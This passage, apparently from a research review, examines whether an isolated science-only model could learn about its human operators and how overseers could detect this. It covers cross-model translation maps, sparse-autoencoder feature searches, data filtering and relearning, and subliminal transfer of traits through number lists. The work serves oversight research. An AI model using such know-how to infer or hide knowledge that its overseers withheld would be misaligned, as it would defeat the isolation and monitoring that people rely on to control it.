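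Yin and colleagues reran this version on COCO and added known pairs to ConsensusAlign as well. The table gives errors (FOSCTTM) for two combinations of a vision model and a language model. GeoWarP already aligns the easier combination well without known pairs, while the harder one is the most difficult of the 21 they tested. The plain rotation used only the known pairs, while GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign also had about 41,000 unpaired photographs and as many captions.

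| Models and method | 0 pairs | 1 pair | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, plain rotation | – | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.0045 |
| Easier, GeoWarP | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.0065 | 0.0049 | 0.0040 |
| Easier, ConsensusAlign | 0.0079 | 0.0060 | 0.0046 | 0.0043 | 0.0037 |
| Harder, plain rotation | – | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.066 | 0.0193 |
| Harder, GeoWarP | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.045 | 0.0227 |
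| Harder, ConsensusAlign | 0.0198 | 0.0175 | 0.0147 | 0.0140 | 0.0116 |

Ten pairs are of little use on their own. With the easier models, a rotation fitted on ten pairs ranks about 5,400 of the 40,500 test captions above the right one, while GeoWarP, which also uses unpaired data, ranks about 260 above it with the same ten pairs. With 1,000 pairs, adding unpaired data makes little difference. In Schnaus and colleagues' own runs, the competing methods that matched GeoWarP's zero-pair result needed between 100 and 500 pairs.

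On the harder combination, ConsensusAlign with ten pairs has a lower error than GeoWarP with 1,000. But ConsensusAlign was already ahead with no pairs, so this comparison overstates how much the ten pairs help. Most of its advantage comes from pooling several models on each side. GeoWarP is also a weak baseline here, since a plain rotation with 1,000 pairs does slightly better. Overseers could pool models by training several chemistry models and giving them all the same molecules, but a science-only model has no other models to pool with.

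The ten pairs mainly made ConsensusAlign more reliable. Averaged over all 21 combinations, its error in five runs ranged from 0.0055 to 0.0147 without pairs and from 0.0056 to 0.0061 with ten. The pairs eliminated the high-error runs without improving the best ones. We would expect this if several translations fit the unpaired data almost equally well and the pairs determined which one the method found. Syrota and colleagues' method sometimes mapped every face to its mirror image, which a few known pairs might well have prevented.

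### Molecules and descriptions with 500 pairs

Kordes and Dorent designed their method, AnchorDOT, for 100 to 500 known pairs and a large number of unpaired items. It first describes every item by its similarities to the anchors. It then looks for a matching π between the two unpaired collections that minimises

Σ π(*i*, *j*) *C*(*i*, *j*) − ε *H*(π).

Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is low if item *i* on one side and item *j* on the other have similar lists. The entropy *H*(π) is larger when the matching is spread over more candidates, and ε sets its weight. Every item must receive the same total share of the matching. Without that rule, a few items, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others and get too many matches. In a test on 400 photographs and their captions, matching each item to its nearest neighbours put the right partner in the top ten about two thirds of the time, while matching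 under the rule did so 80% of the time. The method then trains a small linear network for each side on these matches, so that it can translate new items without using the anchors.

For chemistry, Kordes and Dorent used ChEBI-20, a collection of compounds with written descriptions. The model MoLFormer-XL encoded the molecules, and a separately trained sentence encoder encoded the descriptions. The table shows how often the correct match ranked first, or in the top ten, among held-out items. In each experiment, the comparison method trained the same small networks on the 500 pairs alone.

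| Translation | First, pairs alone | First, AnchorDOT | Top ten, pairs alone | Top ten, AnchorDOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to caption, Flickr30k | 22% | 37% | 60% | 79% |
| Photograph to caption, COCO | 15% | 29% | 55% | 85% |
| Molecule to description | 16% | 22% | 48% | 63% |
| Description to molecule | 15% | 22% | 47% | 64% |

Yin and colleagues' zero-pair method did no better than guessing on molecules and text, so 500 pairs make a large difference. With a few hundred look-ups in a chemical database, plus unpaired molecules and descriptions, overseers can get a usable but coarse translation from a chemistry model into English. Even the pairs alone do much better than chance. The unpaired data help less than they do with photographs, probably because molecules and text share less structure. The SUE method, which relies heavily on the two spaces having the same shape and uses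 the pairs only to connect them, ranked the right description first for only 3% of molecules.

The size of the unpaired sample matters too. On Flickr30k with 500 anchors, AnchorDOT's top-ten accuracy rose from about 63% with 100 unpaired items to 80% with 30,000. Kordes and Dorent also increased the number of anchors and found that training on pairs alone matched AnchorDOT at around 8,000 anchors.

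Kordes and Dorent report that zero-pair methods were close to chance on their encoders, and conclude that independently trained encoders don't share enough structure to be aligned without supervision. This conclusion is too broad for photographs and captions, because GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign both found unsupervised alignments on COCO. Both mostly used larger encoders than Kordes and Dorent, who compared AnchorDOT with older unsupervised methods. For molecules and text, the conclusion agrees with what Yin and colleagues found.

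### Matching individual concepts

A method can translate whole vectors between two models without showing which of their concepts correspond. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* tests both translation and concept correspondence using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Its translation score measures whether one model's features can be used to reconstruct and manipulate the other model's vectors. Its consistency score measures whether the same dictionary entry has the same meaning in both models. Higher is better for both scores.

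The experiments used three vision models and ImageNet photographs, and varied the share of photographs paired across models. With no pairs, training the two sets of features to have the same overall distribution gave a translation score of 0.14, about the same as no alignment, and a consistency score of 0. Pairing one photograph in a thousand raised the scores to 0.60 and 0.54. Pairing one in a hundred raised them to 0.73 and 0.80, and pairing one in ten made almost no further difference.

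Pairing one in a thousand photographs is therefore enough for a partial match, and one in a hundred for a good one. But ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so one in a thousand is still more than a thousand pairs. All three models also processed the same kind of input.

Pairing a random one in a thousand records would be little use for finding a rare concept. Suppose the hypothetical chemistry company has a million records, of which 100 contain a comment about a colleague. Random pairing at that rate gives 1,000 anchors, of which an expected 0.1 contain such a comment. Overseers who want to find a concept of "operator" would have to choose records with these comments deliberately. Kordes and Dorent suggest choosing anchors, instead of drawing them at random, as future work.

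### When a stray trace counts as an anchor

The researchers supplied the known pairs in these experiments. Nobody does this for a science-only model, so a stray trace can be an anchor for the model only if the model has both sides of the pair and some way to identify them as a match.

One of Kordes and Dorent's experiments shows why the second condition matters. They varied how many of the unpaired photographs had their own caption somewhere in the unpaired text, without giving the method the matches. Top-ten accuracy was essentially the same whether all of the photographs had a caption there or none did, because the method had no information about which items belonged together.

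Overseers meet the first condition easily, because they have both models. For the chemistry model, one side of the pair must come from its representations of molecules and instruments, and the other from whatever it has learned of human language or behaviour.

A unit of measurement meets both conditions. If some pressure readings in the logs are in bar and others in psi, the model has both the written label and the physical quantity. It can match them because the readings fit the rest of the physics only if 1 bar equals about 14.5 psi. But this anchor connects notation to pressure, not to the person who chose the unit. At most, the model might learn that readings in psi come from a different group of instruments. Overseers gain more, because a language model has also been trained on discussions of pressure that use "bar". If someone later gave the science-only model ordinary text, units would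 help it interpret that text, much as numerals helped match two languages.

The model may represent the weekly rhythm in the instrument logs as a seven-day cycle with two quiet days, which could help it predict when an instrument will be idle. But nothing in its data stands for a weekend, so it has nothing to match the quiet days to. Overseers have a calendar, so every timestamp gives them a vector paired with a known day of the week. If a control script contained an instruction to put the pump on standby on "Saturday", the word would coincide with a quiet day every week, and the model could connect the two. It would then have a name for one of the quiet days, but nothing else that people associate with Saturdays.

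An author's name can become an anchor in stages. A surname left in the operator field appears in the same records as the molecules its owner made, so the model can connect the name to a style of chemistry. Blevins and Quigley found that such styles are often recognisable from the structures alone. At this point the name only labels a cluster of molecules. But if Okafor is in the operator field and a code comment says to ask Okafor before restarting the pump, the model can use the identical spelling to link its chemistry to a sentence about somebody's role. This is a real anchor, though probably a poor one, because Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree less about rare words, and a surname that appears in a handful of records is very rare. The surname alone is also a weak clue for overseers, who would need the staff list because a language model's training text mentions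 many people called Okafor.

An anchor is useful for translation because it helps to place other items. Ten pairs were enough on COCO because the method also had 41,000 captions to place. In a carefully cleaned scientific dataset, the human side is little more than the traces themselves, and connecting one of them to the chemistry doesn't add to that small collection. A code archive with a million comments is much more dangerous because it contains a large sample of human language as well as the names, units and numerals that could anchor it.

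## Experiments on reading a model through concepts it shares with humans

A translation map from a chemistry model into human language helps overseers only if they can learn something useful from it. Researchers have tried this kind of reading on models trained on photographs, proteins or chess games, with no human language.

### Naming what an image model represents

A network trained only on photographs produces vectors with no words attached. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, attached words by way of CLIP, which places images and captions in one space. They ran ImageNet's training photographs through both the image network and CLIP, and fitted the linear map that minimises the average of

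‖*W*ᵀ*f*(*x*) + *b* − *g*(*x*)‖².

Here *f*(*x*) is the image network's vector for photograph *x*, *g*(*x*) is CLIP's vector for the same photograph, and *W* and *b* are the numbers being fitted. Each photograph provides a known pair of vectors. To look for a concept such as "red food", they encoded the phrase with CLIP's text encoder and measured the angle between that vector and each photograph's translated vector. Once the map is fitted, trying a new phrase takes very little computation.

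The image networks had trained on about 0.3% as many images as CLIP. Even so, networks trained without even class labels could sort photographs into 17 broad groups, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most of the networks recognised colours better than CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues also tested 28 attributes in another set of photographs. They measured how often a photograph with the attribute scored higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75.

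They then did the reverse, turning vectors into words. A classifier stores one vector for each class it can recognise. They translated these vectors into CLIP's space and had a language model turn each into a single word. For all three networks they tried, human raters judged the word relevant to the class's photographs more than 92% of the time.

These figures count successes among names that the researchers chose. They don't measure how much of a network's representation can't be matched to any phrase. The method tends to hide that part, because the map only has to reproduce CLIP's vectors and can discard whatever CLIP doesn't represent. Most of the networks also had longer vectors than CLIP. A linear map from 2,048 numbers to 512, for example, sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, so differences along them can't be detected with any phrase.

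*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* reports that even a good translation between two models doesn't reliably match their individual features. In its human study, participants saw the photographs that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose which of two other sets came from the corresponding feature in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times higher for features with good alignment scores than for features trained without any alignment, so the score measures something that people can recognise.

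### Matching protein features to known biology

Proteins are closer to the science-only case. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, which it processes much as a language model processes words. Each of its six layers stores 320 numbers for every amino acid. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer to rewrite these numbers as

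*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the fixed direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most inputs. Each layer had 10,420 features. They compared the places where each feature was active with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a database of known protein structures and functions.

Simon and Zou's score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated cases that the feature finds. Many features were narrower than the annotations. One was active at just two positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. Its precision was 1, but the annotation covers hundreds of amino acids, so its recall was only 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall by region, which raised it to 1. That is reasonable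 for this feature, but it makes matches easier to get in general.

A feature counted as matched if its F1 was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features qualified, about 24% of the total, and the features covered at most 143 of the 433 annotations. Single neurons produced at most 46 matches, covering 15 annotations. When Simon and Zou shuffled the network's weights, no feature matched a biological annotation, although hundreds still matched individual amino acids. This control, which most of the similarity studies lacked, shows that the matches to biological annotations came from training rather than the network's design.

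Swiss-Prot annotations matched fewer than 20% of the features across all layers. For the rest, Simon and Zou had a language model describe each feature from 40 example proteins. To test the method, they used the descriptions of 1,200 features to predict how strongly proteins would activate each one.

*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features from a protein model with 6 billion parameters. A group of GPT-5 agents had already described every feature. The largest categories were structural motifs (3,096 features), binding sites for other molecules (2,984) and domains (2,254), which are the larger functional units of a protein.

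The descriptions seem to account for every feature, but a description is weaker evidence than a match with an independent database, because a language model can write something plausible about almost any set of examples. The descriptions were also all biological. If a feature tracked which laboratories had submitted a sequence, an annotator looking for biology might well have given it a biological label.

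*ProtSAE* (2025) uses known annotations during training to push features towards known concepts, which produces more matches. The features become easier to name, but they are poor evidence of how much of the original network consists of known biology. *PLM-eXplain* is more useful for estimating that share because it splits each protein vector into a part built from hand-picked known properties and a compressed remainder. Researchers could then test how much worse the predictions become without the remainder.

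Researchers have done similar work on genomes. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) compares the features of a network trained on the human genome with known binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. *PairSAE* (2026) lists a feature study of another genome model, Evo 2.

All such comparisons depend on what biologists have catalogued. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 curated motifs in 2025. An unmatched feature may therefore be a real pattern that nobody has recorded or an artefact of the autoencoder, and the match rate can't distinguish the two.

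### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be read accurately from its network after training. This is encouraging for overseers, but it doesn't mean AlphaZero learned anything about people. King safety, for example, is part of chess and would matter to any strong player.

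Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that humans did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For a given position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines, and solved

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*.

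Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activations along the better and worse lines, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *v*, a term that keeps most of *v*'s entries at zero. The resulting vector *v* points towards something the preferred line has more of. Finding it requires no human labels, which is part of its appeal to people who want to read systems that know more than they do. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a post on the LessWrong forum, connects the study to an argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems.

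Schut and colleagues required that each concept be teachable to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. They then kept only the vectors that could be reconstructed better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 survived. This survival rate doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to humans, because some of the rejected vectors stood for known concepts and others applied to only one position.

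Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
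| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to rule that out, but it would have been hard to recruit because there are few world champions.

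In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked a pawn move, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and still stand better. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying it. The grandmaster learned to apply the concept even though, as Schut and colleagues admit, it isn't clear what unites its examples.

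### What shared concepts leave out

Overseers can read a model this way only through concepts it shares with humans, but developers want a science-only model mainly for what humans don't know yet. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a model that predicts how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Some of the model's features matched known stabilising factors such as disulfide bonds, while others picked out amino acids whose role nobody had described. The familiar features gave the researchers some context for the unfamiliar ones, but interpreting a feature still depended largely on experts examining it by hand. Overseers of a much larger model would have far more of this work to do, mainly on the discoveries they most wanted to check.

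Knowing what a model represents about its input also doesn't explain its answer. Usama and Chang found that language models had a representational similarity score (CKA) of 0.875 in the layers before an answer took shape and 0.274 afterwards. In protein models, attention links determine which parts of a sequence feed into one another. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, cites a finding that up to 63% of a protein model's strongest attention links connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The review points out that this pattern doesn't prove that the model relies on the folded structure for its predictions.

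To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Simon and Zou did this for some of their features and produced interpretable changes in ESM-2's predictions, even for amino acids they hadn't altered directly. An overseer who wanted to use a named feature to explain a decision would need to run the same test on that decision.

### Searching for concepts about people

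Checking for leaked knowledge of people is in one way easier than reading the whole model. When a protein feature matches nothing in Swiss-Prot, a biologist still has to work out what it means, but an overseer checking isolation only needs to test whether it has anything to do with people.

In the hypothetical chemistry company, overseers could encode words such as "operator" or "lunch break" with a language model, map the result into the chemistry model's space, and look at the instrument records closest to it. Moayeri and colleagues did something similar when they searched for photographs of skis with no snow or humans. But their networks and map had been trained on photographs of people, and a map fitted only on molecules can't be relied on to locate "operator".

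A better option for the company is to use the original logs, which it probably still has if it blanked the operators' names before training. Overseers could run the records through the model and compare every feature with the columns they removed, such as who ran the instrument and whether anyone was in the building. This is Simon and Zou's procedure with a staff list in place of Swiss-Prot, and it requires no translation into language. If one feature was active on most of Okafor's records and few others, the model would have learned something tied to Okafor even if it had never processed the name.

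That would still be only a lead, because the feature might represent the kind of chemistry Okafor prefers. Overseers could check whether the feature tracked Okafor or the molecules on days when Okafor ran a colleague's samples.

They would also need to guard against chance matches. Comparing 10,000 features with 500 names means 5 million comparisons, so even a false-match rate of one in a million would produce about five false matches. Checking each match on a fresh set of records would remove most of these, and running the same search on a copy with shuffled weights would show how many matches the network's design alone produces.

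### When the search finds nothing

Moayeri and colleagues found that most of their image networks recognised handwritten digits by name only slightly better than chance. They suggest that the networks may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since this would be of little use for ImageNet photographs. But the failure could also come from CLIP, which was poor at the task too, or from the map, which the researchers had fitted on photographs that mostly aren't about digits. A classifier trained directly on the networks' own vectors for labelled digits would help to separate these explanations, because it bypasses both the map and CLIP.

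The same problem applies to a failed search for "operator". How much it should reassure overseers depends on how often the search would find the concept if it were there. Suppose overseers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model represents its operators, and the search never reports the concept when it is absent. If the search finds the concept 90% of the time when it is present, an empty result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the search finds it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

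Overseers can estimate the search's detection rate by training copies of the model on data with known traces of people added, then counting how often the search finds those traces. The estimate would apply to traces like the ones added, but it would be a poor guide to how well the search detects kinds of knowledge that nobody thought to add.

If a search with a high detection rate finds nothing, that is evidence only that, in the layers and records the overseers tested, no feature tracks the facts about people they had labels for. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss concepts that aren't encoded as a single direction, and most feature methods have the same weakness. A rare concept may not get a feature of its own, because describing 100 unusual records in a million barely reduces an autoencoder's loss. Some of the most worrying concepts also aren't recorded in any log.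 The company can label who was on shift, but it would struggle to label when an operator was inclined to trust the model's output.

Nor does an empty search rule out that the model could work out something about its operators later, from fresh instrument logs.

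## What a restricted model could work out for itself, compared with its overseers

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much a model can work out about a subject its developers withheld. In some, researchers removed a whole subject from the training data. In others, they left hints of a single fact and checked whether the model inferred the fact from them.

### Language models with one subject removed

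In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested for these facts with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is fairly harmless but close to dangerous knowledge. To build a filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier, which let nearly half of them through. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), with and without the filters.

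A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, while guessing gets 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering didn't reduce their general knowledge.

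The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. The researchers trained them for up to 10,000 more steps, on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, and the models still knew less than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

In a later experiment, medical knowledge was much easier to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. After pretraining on roughly 20 billion tokens, the model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical research text from PubMed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The earlier study measured how well a model answered questions, which is harder than predicting the next word of an article. The unfiltered model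 also had no extra training on PubMed, so some of the filtered model's quick gain may have come from learning the style of research articles rather than medicine.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing data on a subject doesn't determine how easily a model can learn it later. A science-only model released without knowledge of people may therefore gain that knowledge if its developers keep training it, for instance on users' questions or operators' corrections.

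Glarou and Jaggi found a way to slow relearning. During pretraining, they periodically adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents, and relearning then took 20 times as much PubMed text. This method would suit isolation badly, because the developers would have to run text about people through the model to train it away from that text.

### When someone supplies the missing information

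O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models now did well, because they could use the information in the abstract even though they had no stored knowledge of the subject.

They could do this because they had been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other English text. A model trained on molecular structures and voltages would gain nothing from a psychology textbook in its prompt, but one trained on journal articles might gain a great deal. So might a model that takes questions in English, since it must have learned some English.

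The filtered language models are in one respect a hard test of isolation, because they kept more than nine tenths of their pretraining documents, including most of biology. They still couldn't supply the missing facts. A science-only model would have far less surrounding material to reason from. But the WMDP-Bio questions cover particulars, such as what researchers observed in one experiment, that no one could deduce from general biology.

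O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge of this kind, which comes from a small share of the documents, and works less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. This would explain why other researchers had less success with filtering. Knowledge of people includes both kinds. The staff list of a laboratory is precise, and a model that never sees it won't guess it. The tendency of people to respond more slowly late in a shift would show up in many kinds of records, so filtering is less likely to remove it.

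### Recognising that something is missing

Removing whole documents also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the medical words and phrases within each document. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the largest scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. An unfiltered model needs only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as that model. When they removed whole documents, the difference was only about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

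Yet when Rathi and Radford trained a simple linear classifier on each model's internal vectors, it separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. They suggest that the classifier was mostly separating words the model had been trained on from words it hadn't. In support of this, the filtered models did much worse at distinguishing text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

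A model can represent a subject as unfamiliar while knowing almost nothing about it. If inspectors found that a chemistry model's vectors separate comments about people from other comments, they would learn little about what the model understands. They would learn more if the vectors distinguished comments by colleagues who trust the instrument from comments by colleagues who doubt it.

What a model can learn about a deleted word also depends on how developers delete it. Rathi and Radford tried replacing each medical token with a marker, and also tried leaving it visible without training the model to predict it. The second method keeps sentences intact, but they note that the model might then learn something about the word from its context. The hypothetical chemistry company could likewise blank the operator field or leave the surnames visible without training the model to predict them. The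 model could still use visible surnames to predict which molecules come next, but if the field were blank in every record, it could learn only that the field exists.

The best evidence that a model can learn from stray fragments is an older result that Rathi and Radford recall. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and the model learned some basic French. But GPT-2 already had excellent English to build on, and the surrounding text often helped explain the French. In the example they give, an English sentence about not being very clever introduces a French phrase with nearly the same meaning. A comment about lunch in a pump's control script has no such context, unless the model has also read a great deal of other human language.

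### Working out the name of a city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact it had never been told. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between these hidden cities and known ones. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities more than 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one.

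When asked to name the city, the models were right 56% of the time. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong answers were foods from neighbouring countries. The training examples had not mentioned food, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. They did badly when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, so the inference seems to have happened during training.

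The task is literally to find a point from its distances to anchors. On a globe, exact distances to three suitable cities would be enough, so using thousands of examples was a very inefficient way to learn a location. It matters more for isolation that GPT-3.5 had already learned where Sydney and Paris were. Fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to a place that appeared many times in the model's training data.

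A model trained only on distances and directions between numbered cities could work out how the cities are arranged and predict distances it had never seen. It could not work out that one of them is called Paris, or what people eat there. GPT-3.5 recovered the city's identity by linking City 50337 to Paris, and made modest use of it by answering questions about food, but it relied on text from its earlier training for both.

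Two of the other tasks more closely resemble the situation of a model reading instrument logs. In one, the models predicted the flips of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at 90% confidence, so no single example could reveal the bias. The models rarely named the bias correctly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more probability to "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. In the other task, a pair of hidden arithmetic rules generated the data. The data had no label, such as "City 50337", for what the models had to discover, just as logs with blank operator fields have no labels for the operators. The models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.

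Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that matter for safety. They were judging GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks they gave to both. They repeated the logic puzzle, but not the cities task, on an open model, Llama 3. Later papers, such as *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), have extended this work to models that use facts from earlier training to explain later examples.

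Some related results show that a small hint can be enough for a model that has read enough. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another experiment, in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. The names had this effect because the model had already learned what else goes with the 19th century. Old bird names might well survive in a scientific archive, but a science-only model would have learned only that some names appear together.

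### Traits that pass through unrelated numbers

Developers who run short of scientific data may have a language model generate more, which could introduce human traits in a less visible way. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass a preference to another model through data that seem unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

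Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting weights that teacher and student share. A simplified version of their argument supposes that the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. For any unrelated input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the size of the step. The inner product of this movement with the teacher's change is

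⟨Δ, η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ⟩ = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore can't move away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about, and normally moves towards it. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

A student whose starting weights differ from its teacher's can still pick up a trait, but usually much less of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers and compared them with control students whose teacher had no added preference. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the favoured animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting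 weights and training data order, 19% of the students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures.

Other results on transfer between model families are mixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that after training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Abilities can also pass between copies of a model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student became better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student built on a different model gained almost nothing. Nief and colleagues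 consider the effect fragile and tie it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights, but Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained all the weights.

Developers who train a science-only model from scratch on numbers or text generated by a language model should therefore expect little hidden transfer. The risk would be much larger if they started from a copy of that language model, but the result would hardly be a science-only model.

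Training on the teacher's probabilities is also riskier than training on its text, because the student learns how likely the teacher considers every possible next token, including tokens that never appear in the text. Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed this way between different models, and that matching pairs had no consistent advantage. A teacher that liked bears put bear-related tokens among its ten most likely ones over a hundred times as often as before, even though the text didn't mention animals. If a language model supplied the probabilities for chemistry text, they could expose the student to words about people in every sentence. Developers can avoid most of this exposure by using only the text, or by limiting the probabilities to a list of scientific tokens.

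All of these students had been trained on ordinary text before the experiment and already had a concept of cats or bears, which a science-only model wouldn't have. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most tests can't show whether a student takes on the teacher's preference or just produces the favoured concept more often. Tang and colleagues also found that students taken from very early in pretraining acquired almost nothing from teachers with a strong preference, so picking up a trait depends on what the student has already learned. A model that had learned only chemistry might pick up only the teacher's slightly odd choice of numbers.

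The visible content of generated data is probably the larger problem. A language model that writes chemistry exercises will tend to include people in them, as human writers do, such as a student who spills acid or a supervisor who wants the result by Monday.

### What overseers have and the model lacks

The translation experiments allow a fairly direct comparison between the model and its overseers. The table applies to a model with no tools and no contact with the outside world beyond its inputs and outputs.

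| What helps to find a translation map | Overseers | Science-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of each space | As many vectors as they want from it and from a language model | Its own vectors, and whatever human material is in its data |
| Known pairs | Hundreds or thousands, from databases and staff records | Only traces that its own data happen to connect |
| Choice of inputs | Any molecule, log or edited record | Only what developers and users provide |
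| Access to activations | Can record and compare every layer | Computes with them, but can't readily save or compare them |
| Several encoders | Can train several science models and use many language models | Has only itself |
| A way to check the answer | Held-back pairs, and experiments that change a feature | Only whether its predictions improve during training |

The overseers have the advantage in every row, and the first row is the most important. Every zero-pair method that worked needed vectors from both spaces, usually thousands of them. A restricted model doesn't have the samples it would need, and greater intelligence can't replace them.

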